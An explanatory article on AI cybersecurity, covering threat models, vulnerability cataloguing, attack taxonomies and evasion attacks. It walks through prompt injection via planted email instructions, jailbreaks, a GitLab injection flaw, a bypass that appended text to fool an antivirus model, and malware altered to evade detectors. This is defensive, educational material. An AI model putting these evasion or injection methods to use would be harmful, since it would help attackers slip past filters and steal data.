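# Cybersecurity of AI systems and the use of AI in security operations

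## How AI systems are built, attacked and defended, and who studies them

The cybersecurity of artificial intelligence covers both protecting AI systems from people who want to corrupt, copy or misdirect them and using AI to protect other systems, for instance by spotting intruders in a company's network or repairing faults in its software. Research on attacking AI predates today's chatbots. In 2006, researchers showed how to corrupt a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms, and in 2008 a spam filter, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the standard reference on such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By their count, the field, known academically as adversarial machine learning, produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

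Attackers also use AI, to automate hacking and to commit fraud with faked voices and faces. Institutes usually treat this as a separate question. *AI Cybersecurity*, the research programme of GCSCC, a cybersecurity centre at Oxford University, distinguishes the security of AI, AI for security, and AI-enabled threats. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile makes the same division, using the verbs secure, defend and thwart. The separation is worth keeping because evidence on one question rarely answers another. For example, a test showing that a model can break into a server doesn't establish whether a company can safely connect its own chatbot to its mailboxes. Attackers' use of AI affects defenders mainly through speed, because a faster attacker leaves them less time to notice an intrusion or fix a flaw.

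### An email filter, later joined by an assistant

A company that wants to keep fraudulent mail out of its inboxes starts by collecting data, such as a few hundred thousand old messages, each labeled harmless or malicious. A training program then searches for the numbers that best separate the two groups. In a very simple filter, each feature of a message has one number, and the filter adds up the numbers for the features present. For example, the word "invoice" might count for 1.2, "urgent" for 0.9 and a sender in the address book for −2.5, with every message starting from −1. A message from an unknown sender that contains both words then has a total, z, of 1.1, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a 0.75 probability that the message is malicious. The same message from a known sender totals −1.4, which gives a probability of 0.20. If the company quarantines everything above 0.7,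 the filter blocks the first message and delivers the second.

The training program starts the numbers at arbitrary values and corrects them repeatedly. For each labelled message, it calculates the probability that the message is malicious, compares it with the label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) and adjusts every number used in the calculation slightly to reduce the gap. If a malicious message scores 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so with a step size of 0.1 the numbers for "invoice" and "urgent" each rise by 0.025. After many passes through the whole collection, the numbers settle.

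These learned numbers are the weights. The weights and the architecture that uses them (here just a sum and a formula) form the model. An AI system is the model plus the software, data, tools and hardware around it. A system can still work safely when its model is fooled. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes a self-driving car whose vision model mistakes a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The car may still stop if its radar picks up crossing traffic or if its software forbids crossing blind intersections at speed. An intruder with an administrator's password can also defeat a system whose model is sound, by switching the filter off.

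Once deployed, the filter scores live mail, and someone has to choose the score above which messages are quarantined. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also more legitimate invoices. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags. Even a low rate causes problems at high volume. If 50,000 harmless messages arrive each day, a 1% rate puts 500 of them in quarantine. Fraud changes, so the company keeps updating the model. Staff report bad mail that got through, and those reports become labels for the next round of training.

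An outsider can reach this filter at several points without breaking into anything. Strangers write some of the mail it is trained on and choose the wording of the messages they send to the live filter. Someone with a stolen staff account can report honest mail, and someone who tampers with a supplier's model reaches all of that supplier's customers. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by when they happen. Poisoning interferes with training, while evasion alters an input to a model already in use. Lohn points out that, unlike hacking as people usually picture it, neither requires direct access to the target.

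Some time later the company adds an assistant that summarises mail and drafts replies. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a model that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. An AI developer has already trained the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions. The company may fine-tune it again on its own past correspondence. Often the company never holds the model's weights. Its software instead sends each request to the developer's computers through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another and receives responses. Once the company lets the assistant search files, book meetings or send mail by itself, it becomes an agent, an AI system that takes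 actions through tools with limited human input.

Vassilev and colleagues call systems like the filter predictive AI and systems like the assistant generative AI. Despite the attention on chatbots, predictive systems still made up most industrial use as of early 2025. The filter has only two possible outputs, and an attacker usually wants the wrong one. An attack on the assistant can aim at anything the assistant can write or do, such as forwarding a contract to a stranger or producing text the developer has tried to forbid.

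The assistant can also be attacked in more ways. An attacker can tamper with the web pages used in its original training, the examples used for fine-tuning, or the documents it looks up while working. The largest change is in how it processes the mail itself. The filter only scores a message, but the LLM receives the message in the same stream of text as the user's request, so it can treat a sentence written by a stranger as an instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, had no equivalent against the filter.

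### What attackers want, know and can do

Security specialists classify harms by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can see it, and the assistant breaches it by quoting a salary letter to an outsider. Integrity means that data and results are correct and free of tampering. It is lost when the filter passes a forged invoice as harmless. Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker could compromise it by poisoning the filter's training data until the filter quarantines so much legitimate mail that staff turn it off.

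Lohn found in 2020 that integrity attacks had drawn the most attention and availability attacks the least. Vassilev and colleagues note that machine learning researchers tend to write "privacy" where the rest of the security world writes "confidentiality", and that they use it for both leaked training data and leaked details of the model. A single attack can compromise both integrity and confidentiality. For example, a message that tricks an AI assistant into forwarding files corrupts its behaviour and then leaks information.

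A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For the filter, a modest threat model might assume that the attacker wants to get one forged invoice delivered, can send unlimited emails, and knows nothing about the weights. A stronger one might assume that the attacker controls some of the training data or the source code of the training program. The filter might hold up well against the first attacker and fail completely against the second.

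An attack is much easier when the attacker can see inside the model. In the toy filter, such an attacker can see that "urgent" adds 0.9 to the total. Dropping the word lowers the total from 1.1 to 0.2 and the probability from 0.75 to 0.55, which is below the cut-off. The attacker can work this out without sending any test emails. Real models have millions or billions of weights, too many to inspect by eye, but a computer can calculate in much the same way how each small change to an input would change the score. An attack that uses this inside knowledge is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results. Against the filter, that means sending many versions of the invoice and learning which ones arrive, and each attempt leaves a trace that the company might notice.

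Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the access that an ordinary user has, while white-box tests show how a system would fare in the worst case. This summary fits a model behind an API, but it fits less well when a developer publishes the weights, because every attacker then has most of what a white-box attack requires. Strictly, such an attack is still grey-box if the training data stays private.

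### Watching for attacks and fixing flaws

No filter stops every attack, so larger organisations keep a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors their systems and investigates and responds to attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)* that preventing attacks comes first, and that a SOC limits the damage from those that get past the preventive measures.

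A security operations centre (SOC) works from logs, the records that computers keep of events such as logins and file transfers. *To SOC or not to SOC*, a 2023 NCSC article by David S, describes the usual arrangement. A security information and event management (SIEM) tool gathers logs from many sources, looks for connections between them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which to investigate and in what order.

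Suppose a forged message gets through to the company and an employee types a password into a fake login page. Twenty minutes later, somebody logs in to that account from a country where the company has no staff and begins downloading files. Either event alone might be innocent, because employees go on holiday and have busy afternoons, but a rule that links the two raises an alert. An analyst puts the alert near the top of the queue, and the security team traces the login back to the message and finds the same message in eleven other inboxes. The team then locks the account, deletes the remaining copies and resets the passwords of anyone who clicked.

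Not everyone needs such a team. David S argues that a simple service built from standard cloud components, with tight access control, may manage with its cloud provider's monitoring tools and its own operations staff. Hiring an outside SOC saves effort, but its analysts may not know how the customer's systems fit together, and they often need that knowledge to tell whether a strange event is dangerous.

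The other half of routine defence is removing flaws before anyone exploits them. A vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The software's maker writes the patch, but it protects only the customers who install it, and attackers take advantage of the delay before they do. Organisations worldwide identify flaws using a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each publicly disclosed vulnerability in the catalogue has one record, so that different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same problem.

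The catalogue is growing very fast. It gained 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported more than 67,000 entries for 2026 by 18 September, with a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. The total had already exceeded that forecast and reached six figures by 18 November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). These are counts of disclosures, which rise when more people or more AI tools look for flaws, so a higher count does not by itself show that software has become more dangerous.

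Ordinary software is easier to patch than a model because a programmer can often find the faulty lines and replace them. The toy filter's weakness for invoices without the word "urgent" comes from its weights as a whole, so there is no faulty line to replace, and retraining may fix that weakness but create another. Lohn compared such weaknesses to hardware flaws, which are hard to fix, and judged that retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack on it.

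### The institutes

The organisations that study how AI systems are built, attacked and defended differ in who funds them and in whether they produce standards, guidance, test results or advice.

| Institute | Who pays | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | US government (Department of Commerce) | Voluntary standards and guidelines; some testing |
| ETSI, a European standards body | Mostly its members, including companies and governments | Technical standards |
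| NCSC | UK government, as part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Guidance; help with serious incidents |
| CISA, the US cyber defence agency | US government (Department of Homeland Security) | Guidance and warnings; coordination of disclosures |
| BSI, Germany's information-security office | German federal government | Guidance, technical rules, certification |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mostly the EU budget | Guidance, threat reports, support for certification |
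| RAND | Largely US government contracts, plus grants | Research and policy advice |
| MITRE | Largely US government contracts | Technical research; shared catalogues such as CVE |
| Software Engineering Institute, at Carnegie Mellon University | Mainly the US defence department | Research, tools, coordination of disclosures |
| CSET, at Georgetown University | Largely philanthropic grants | Policy analysis |
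| CETaS, at the Alan Turing Institute | Largely UK public money | Policy research on security |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government (science department) | Tests of advanced models; research |

Few of these organisations can compel anyone to act. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) notes that NIST is a non-regulatory agency. Its guidelines are influential because customers, investors and regulators favour firms that follow them. NIST also houses the federal centre that evaluates the most advanced models, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

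An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. So when NIST (2026) invites comments on a draft about attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", it means familiar AI agents, not machines beyond human ability.

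Testing bodies produce different and narrower evidence than advisers do. In April 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, in a simulated environment. They reported that they could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A policy centre such as CSET can cover much broader subjects, such as military use or international norms, but it relies heavily on other people's experiments for technical facts.

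Defenders worldwide depend on the CVE catalogue, which MITRE runs under a contract with CISA, the catalogue's only sponsor. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) put the contract's value at $57.8 million. In April 2025 the contract came within hours of lapsing before CISA extended it by 11 months. Hartman, then a senior CISA official, blamed contract administration and denied any shortage of funds.

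People also move between the institutes' projects. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Cisco, a maker of network equipment, helped write NIST's 2025 reference on attacks. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), names nine authors, seven of whom work at MITRE. In Britain, the government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 to bring together Oxford, the Turing Institute, two ministries, the intelligence agencies and the innovation company Plexal. This pooling makes sense in a field with few specialists, but when two institutes give the same account of a threat, they may well be drawing on the same few people, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between independent sources.

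## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

A vulnerability is usually defined as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit" security policy. This definition comes from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which coordinates disclosures between researchers and software makers. CERT lists software defects, design decisions, configuration, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment as possible causes. A system can therefore be vulnerable even if every part works as its makers intended.

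*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) examines how well this definition fits AI. It summarises a July 2022 workshop that CSET and a Stanford cyber policy programme held for people from industry, universities, government and the law. Its conclusions are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the workshop took place four months before ChatGPT was released.

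### Four hard cases

Sunglasses make it harder for a face-recognition system to identify the wearer. Musser and colleagues use this example to show how hard it is to separate an attack from ordinary behaviour. Under the CERT definition, whether this weakness is a vulnerability depends on what the system is for, even if the model is the same. If a phone stays locked because its owner is wearing sunglasses, nobody has violated a security policy. If a casino relies on cameras to keep out banned gamblers, a banned gambler can violate its policy by wearing sunglasses. The wearer's intentions determine whether an attack has happened, but not whether the casino's system is vulnerable.

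It is harder to decide whether a chatbot has a vulnerability when someone talks it into a rude answer, because an "implicit security policy" can be read to cover almost anything the operator would dislike. The NCSC counts offensive content among the possible effects of prompt injection. Companies disagree about whether to accept reports of such output. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and their policies on which flaws outsiders may report. Among the policies that mentioned harmful or insecure output, ten accepted reports of it and twelve refused them. For jailbreaking, which means talking a model past its developer's restrictions, three accepted reports and eight refused.

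Google refused on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That distinction seems sensible for rude output. Someone who gets a chatbot to insult them in private has harmed nobody else, but a stranger whose email makes a company's assistant insult its customers has tampered with the company's output. The distinction works less well when a jailbreak produces something like working malware, because the harm then extends beyond the session.

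A classifier that is wrong on rare inputs has an accuracy problem, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from their subject. But the error becomes a security problem once someone who profits from it can choose the input. For example, a company's mail filter might do badly on invoices in Estonian because it saw few of them in training. This does little harm until a fraudster notices and starts writing in Estonian. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a failure was deliberate. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the UK Foreign Office, lists this ambiguity among the ways states could misjudge each other.

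An ordinary bug in the server that hosts a model is plainly a vulnerability. According to the security company Expel, Langflow, a visual tool for assembling AI applications from building blocks, had flaws that let outsiders run code on its servers because it didn't check who was sending requests. Definitions differ on whether such flaws count as AI vulnerabilities. Musser and colleagues define the term broadly, as a vulnerability in an AI system, including one that arises when a model interacts with the components around it. Others reserve it for attacks on the model, and the choice of definition greatly changes the statistics.

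### How AI flaws differ from ordinary ones

Musser and colleagues describe four ways in which AI vulnerabilities differ from those in traditional software. An AI vulnerability generally results from the training data and the training algorithm together. Patching it may require retraining the model, or may be impossible. It may be short-lived or exist in only one version of a model. People are often deeply unsure whether something counts as a vulnerability.

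The claim about origins is true of flaws in the model itself. A developer can't reliably tell from the data or the training program which inputs will cause errors in the finished model, and after training there are far too many possible inputs to test. Nobody tests ordinary software on every input either, but a programmer can read the code and reason about what it will do. Many flaws in AI systems, though, have a more familiar origin in the applications that use the models. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record a working group's view that most issues arise there.

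Vendors' policies support the claim about patching. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI on issues that "cannot be fixed directly" and Google's view that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Musser and colleagues point out that retraining can also make a model worse at its normal work. But a company can sometimes fix the system without changing the model. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion thread closed to outsiders. The flaw's public record, republished by the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL, lists the software releases that are no longer affected. GitLab presumably didn't need to retrain a language model to produce them. The model may still follow planted instructions, but GitLab only had to stop them from exposing private issues.

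Flaws in a model can be short-lived because some companies retrain constantly. UKAuthority, reporting on the NCSC's principles for machine learning, noted that each new version needs a fresh security assessment, which for some applications could mean several a day. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* instead treats model weaknesses as properties of machine learning in general, because attackers can use the same families of attack against any model they can query without restriction. Both observations can be right, since a particular attack may stop working after retraining while the model remains vulnerable to others of the same kind. The lasting weakness matters more to defenders because an attacker can look for a new attack that exploits it.

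Musser and colleagues concede that uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability may not be unique to AI. The CVE Board, for example, was discussing what to do about catalogue entries that remain permanently in dispute. But vendors split ten to twelve on whether to accept reports of harmful output, and that disagreement is about whole categories of flaw, which is a bigger problem than a dispute over one entry.

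Even so, the workshop participants were not persuaded that AI flaws needed separate tools. They thought existing ones, such as the CVE catalogue and standard severity scores, were probably broad enough for many of these flaws. Musser and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't regard flaws in deep learning models as different in kind from other vulnerabilities. But they warned companies against making existing security teams responsible for AI flaws without extra training and resources, and several participants thought these flaws were in some ways closer to algorithmic bias than to software bugs.

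Their position is convincing for a company deciding which risks to accept, because it can make that decision without a patch, either by restricting what the system is allowed to do or by keeping a flawed model running and watching it closely. The position is weaker for tools that track individual flaws, which work best when a flaw stays the same from month to month and customers can install a fix.

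### Three ways of sorting attacks

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life when it happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index groups attacks mainly by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy, with separate headings for misuse of generative systems and supply-chain attacks. A method can appear under several headings. For example, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, is listed under availability, integrity and privacy.

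The NCSC's 2026 paper sorts attacks into seven classes by method, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. Two involve learning about a model or its data, through characterisation or inversion. Two more corrupt the training, by poisoning the data or training the model maliciously. The other three involve manipulating a model's inputs, manipulating its stored files and attacking its hardware. A table links each class to one or more of eight attacker goals, such as reconnaissance, wasting resources, evading detection and extracting data. The NCSC limits the scheme to attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to machine learning. It regards standard security controls as the foundation and says many of the additional defences are not yet mature or widely deployed.

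MITRE's ATLAS breaks an attack into steps. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of doing it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 112 techniques and sub-techniques, and 33 case studies in September 2025. The training company EC-Council has since reported 16 tactics, 170 techniques, and 57 case studies. Some of the growth reflects a deliberate effort to cover agents and LLMs. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

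ATLAS includes both techniques that real attackers have used and techniques that have only worked in research or demonstrations. Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique one of three maturity levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

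The table below shows how the schemes differ, using the GitLab flaw and an intrusion through one of Langflow's unprotected servers as examples. The GitLab flaw's record listed no known exploitation, so the table classifies the attack that the flaw made possible.

| Scheme | Theft of a private GitLab issue | Intrusion through a Langflow server |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Prompt injection, under privacy compromises | Outside its subject |
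| NCSC | Model input manipulation, with the goal of extracting data | Outside its subject, as an ordinary cyberattack |
| ATLAS | A chain of steps, from planting the prompt to taking the data out | One step in an attack on an AI system |

All three schemes cover the GitLab case, though they would classify it differently. If the attacker had used the same method to corrupt the assistant's answers, NIST's heading would change to integrity, while the NCSC's class would stay the same and only the goal would change. An analyst counting attacks on AI would leave out the Langflow server case under the NIST or NCSC scheme but could include it under ATLAS. The NCSC also has a class for attacks on hardware, and NIST's index has no heading for them.

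For a company planning its defences, ATLAS is probably the most useful of the three, because defenders can break the chain at any step. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) describes how MITRE used it to map incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, and looked for the techniques attackers depended on most. The NIST scheme is better suited to research and guidance, where people need to agree on names. For example, Australia's signals agency, ASD (2025), used NIST's terms to label risks in the AI supply chain.

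### Reporting a flaw

Some AI flaws have entries in the CVE catalogue. The GitLab flaw is CVE-2024-3303, and in 2026 Expel was tracking 50 entries for Anthropic's Claude products, all in the tools that let Claude run commands and read files. The organisations that assign CVE numbers, often the software makers themselves, follow the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*. By October 2025 a working group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get a number, covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files.

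NVIDIA argues that models should almost never get a CVE number. A CVE number is useful when it helps customers find and fix a particular product, but a notice that a model is open to adversarial inputs would be true of every model. NVIDIA compares the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as a command. The database works as designed, and the website is at fault. The one exception NVIDIA considers is a deliberately poisoned model, because customers could then identify and avoid a specific file.

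Much of this is persuasive, but NVIDIA also argues that the model is behaving as expected. That argument carries little weight under the CERT definition, which includes design decisions among the causes of a vulnerability. NVIDIA's approach also leaves a practical gap, because customers would want to know if one published model were much easier to manipulate than its rivals, and no catalogue entry would record it.

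MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of flaw rather than individual cases. It suits AI better because it doesn't require a product with a patch. Its entries cover unsafe handling of text used in prompts and, as Cisco describes, failure to validate AI output and recognition systems that handle manipulated inputs badly. The casino's sunglasses problem would fit the last of these fairly well. The categories are still unsettled, though. CIRCL reproduces guidance that jailbreaking, and prompts from untrustworthy outside sources, may belong under a different entry from ordinary prompt injection.

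Severity scores suit some AI flaws but not others. The most common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is based on how easily someone can exploit a flaw and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. This works for stolen data, but a rude answer has almost no effect on any of the three. CISA uses simpler labels and rated the GitLab flaw as having no known exploitation, being hard to automate and having "total" technical impact. The last label seems high for a flaw described as exposing a private issue. Unreliable attacks cause another problem. Meta excludes results that "cannot consistently be reproduced", but an attack on a chatbot may be worth repeating even if it works only one time in twenty.

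Piao and colleagues found four vendors, including Microsoft, with their own severity frameworks specifically for AI, while Google assesses both impact and probability. Of 33 programmes that publicly offered money for AI flaws, 20 paid on the same terms as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less. Vendors were most willing to accept reports of threats to data and to their own property. All nine policies that mentioned data access accepted reports about it, and nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction (copying a model through its answers) accepted reports about that.

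A researcher who finds a flaw may still have no public way to report it. Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies that built models, only 8% lacked a channel. The sample came from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner, so it is probably a poor guide to small start-ups.

Official schemes are still mostly voluntary. In January 2025 CISA issued a playbook on how AI companies and their customers could share information about incidents and vulnerabilities. SecurityBrief reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has since gained the right to assign CVE numbers, at first only for flaws in its own tools, and that its AI foundation is studying how well the CVE catalogue handles agents. In Britain, ministers are considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's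 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objected that the plans placed no obligation on AI developers and that only operators of essential services might have to report.

### Whether attacking a model is illegal

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to access information on a computer without authorisation. Many attacks on AI don't involve unauthorised access, such as sending a misleading image to a public service or posting poisoned text on one's own website. The act also forbids knowingly sending a program, information or a command that damages a computer without authorisation, and it defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of data or a system. This might cover some poisoning and evasion, but it isn't obvious that it would cover a persuasive sentence typed into a chatbot.

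Musser and colleagues nevertheless recommended leaving the law unchanged. They expected existing laws to cover most malicious attacks. Fraud law, for example, would cover a forged invoice that slips past a filter. They also feared that a new offence of "AI hacking" would cover harmless conduct, as critics have long said the existing act does. They preferred to see how the courts dealt with real cases.

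That was reasonable advice, because it is hard to write a law that forbids fooling a face-recognition system without also covering someone who is just wearing sunglasses. Researchers who test systems in good faith have the most to lose from the uncertainty. A company can protect them by authorising the testing in advance, but Piao and colleagues found such authorisation in only 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

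### How often attackers use AI-specific methods

Nobody has a reliable count of AI vulnerabilities. Figures for AI-related entries in the CVE catalogue in 2024 range from four to about 1,600. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, but not in secondary tools, and found four, all involving prompt injection. The higher figure comes from the security company Trend Micro, as cited in Black Kite's *The AI Factor*, which also gives more than 2,100 for 2025, or 4.42% of that year's entries.

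In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 and classed 1.57% as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of those, roughly 1,300 entries, were traditional flaws in the software supply chain around AI. The other third, about 670, involved attacks on AI in NIST's sense. Individual labels may be wrong because AI assigned them, but the proportions are consistent with the CVE working group's view that most problems lie outside the model.

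Attackers ignore most of these flaws. Expel found evidence of exploitation for only about 50 (4.2%) of more than 1,250 entries for AI products. The number used in real attacks is probably lower, because Expel's evidence included published demonstrations and forecasts of exploitation. The Langflow flaws were among the most serious, and CISA listed one of them as exploited in March 2026. An attacker needed no knowledge of machine learning to use them.

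The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, can't show how common attacks are because, as Musser and colleagues observed, it mainly records failures and misuse, not deliberate manipulation. Piao and colleagues later analysed 1,130 of its entries and found that most of the incidents they could link to vendors concerned unsafe content.

The evidence on ordinary intrusion is much better. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks between September 2025 and August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or exploitation of a remote service. These figures cover all systems, not just AI, and an attack on an exposed AI server could be counted as a flaw in a public-facing application.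 Still, they suggest that AI-specific methods are not a common way into a large organisation.

Some AI-specific attacks surely go unrecorded. Musser and colleagues noted that many security teams lack the expertise to recognise them and that companies have little incentive to disclose them. When a fraudulent email gets past a machine-learning filter, the victim will probably report the fraud, but nobody will record the attack on the filter.

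In 2023 Musser and colleagues judged that attacks on AI had mostly occurred in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting deep learning systems. They were thinking mainly of altered images, poisoned datasets and reconstructed private data, and they acknowledged that spammers had been evading filters for decades. Their judgement is now out of date for attacks on LLMs and agents. By March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues were reporting that attacks on AI had been demonstrated under real-world conditions and were steadily growing in sophistication and impact, and in 2026 MITRE was investigating the incidents involving OpenClaw. The judgement has held up better for altered images and poisoned datasets, since there is still little public evidence of criminals using them. Musser and colleagues expected attacks to become most common where defeating a model brought a clear financial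 or strategic benefit, and an assistant with access to a company's mail and files gives attackers much more to steal than an image classifier does.

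## Evasion: inputs altered so that a model misjudges them

The fraudster who dropped the word "urgent" to get a forged invoice past the toy mail filter was carrying out an evasion attack. The attacker starts with an input x that the model classifies correctly and searches for a change d that makes the model give a different output for x + d. The change has to stay within some limit, such as a maximum shift in any one feature, because otherwise the attacker could just swap the forged invoice for an honest one. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

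Evasion differs from ordinary error because an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that the model will misjudge. A detector can catch 99% of the malware in a test set and still miss nearly every sample altered to evade it, because an ordinary test set contains few such samples. Unlike poisoning, evasion does not change the model's weights. It aims only at a wrong classification, whereas prompt injection aims to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. One email can combine the two by getting past a filter and then giving instructions to the AI assistant that reads it.

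Researchers had evaded simple spam filters by 2004, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to calculate input changes that cause neural networks to make errors.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and labels an input malicious if its score, the weighted sum of the features, is above zero. One malicious file scores 2, which the formula used for the mail filter converts to a probability of 0.88. The attacker can shift each feature by at most 0.05. Lowering a feature with a positive weight by 0.05, or raising one with a negative weight by the same amount, reduces the score by 0.005. Doing this to all 1,000 features lowers the score by 5, to −3, and the probability drops to 0.05.

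Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.16, so a model can cope well with noise and still fail against an attacker. The combined effect of an attacker's shifts grows in proportion to the number of features, while that of random shifts grows only with the square root of that number. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so shifts far too small for a person to notice can add up to a large effect.

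Neural networks often behave almost linearly close to a given input. A white-box attacker can therefore change every feature slightly in the direction that pushes the model towards a mistake, then recalculate the directions and repeat. With recent methods, a black-box attacker typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, since an input that fools one model often fools others built for the same task.

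### Malware has to keep working

Someone attacking an image classifier can set any pixel to any permitted value and still have a valid image. Malware is harder to alter. A detector usually classifies a program by features extracted from it, such as the functions it calls and the permissions it requests. An attacker can calculate which features would best evade the detector, but there may be no working program that has them.

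Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formalised this difference between the feature space, which contains numerical representations of programs, and the problem space, which contains the programs themselves. They set four constraints on a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the program must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the change must survive any processing before classification, such as the removal of unused code. Changes also have side effects, because code added for one helpful feature brings other features with it, some of which may make the program look more suspicious.

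These constraints make evasion harder but don't prevent it. Pierazzi and colleagues, working with 170,000 Android apps, automatically transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded both a leading detector and a version of it hardened against evasion, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. Adding material is useful to attackers because it leaves the malicious part intact. A fraudster facing the toy filter could likewise keep every word of the forged invoice and add enough phrases typical of honest mail to lower the total.

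A commercial antivirus product had failed in much the same way earlier in 2019. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber identified the features that the product's neural network associated with harmless programs. Appending certain text to a malicious file was then often enough to make the product accept it. This reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, and on 50% in Cylance's own tests. Within three days, the company deployed a patch that removed the most easily manipulated features and added checks for tampering.

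The CERT Coordination Center nevertheless expected that attackers could still deceive the model by altering the remaining features. It based this partly on an analogy with image models and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception harder. The Android experiment, published a few months later, suggested that the Center was right.

Vassilev and colleagues describe criminals' attempts to evade a commercial detector of phishing pages. Investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector's image model had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change. Because the sample included only pages marked as uncertain, it can't show how many fooled the model outright, but it suggests that criminals often don't need such calculations.

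### Adversarial training and certified defences

The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the model on altered inputs. For each training example, the program searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered example. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + d, y), where L measures the error, x is the original input, y is its correct label and the maximum is over all permitted changes d.

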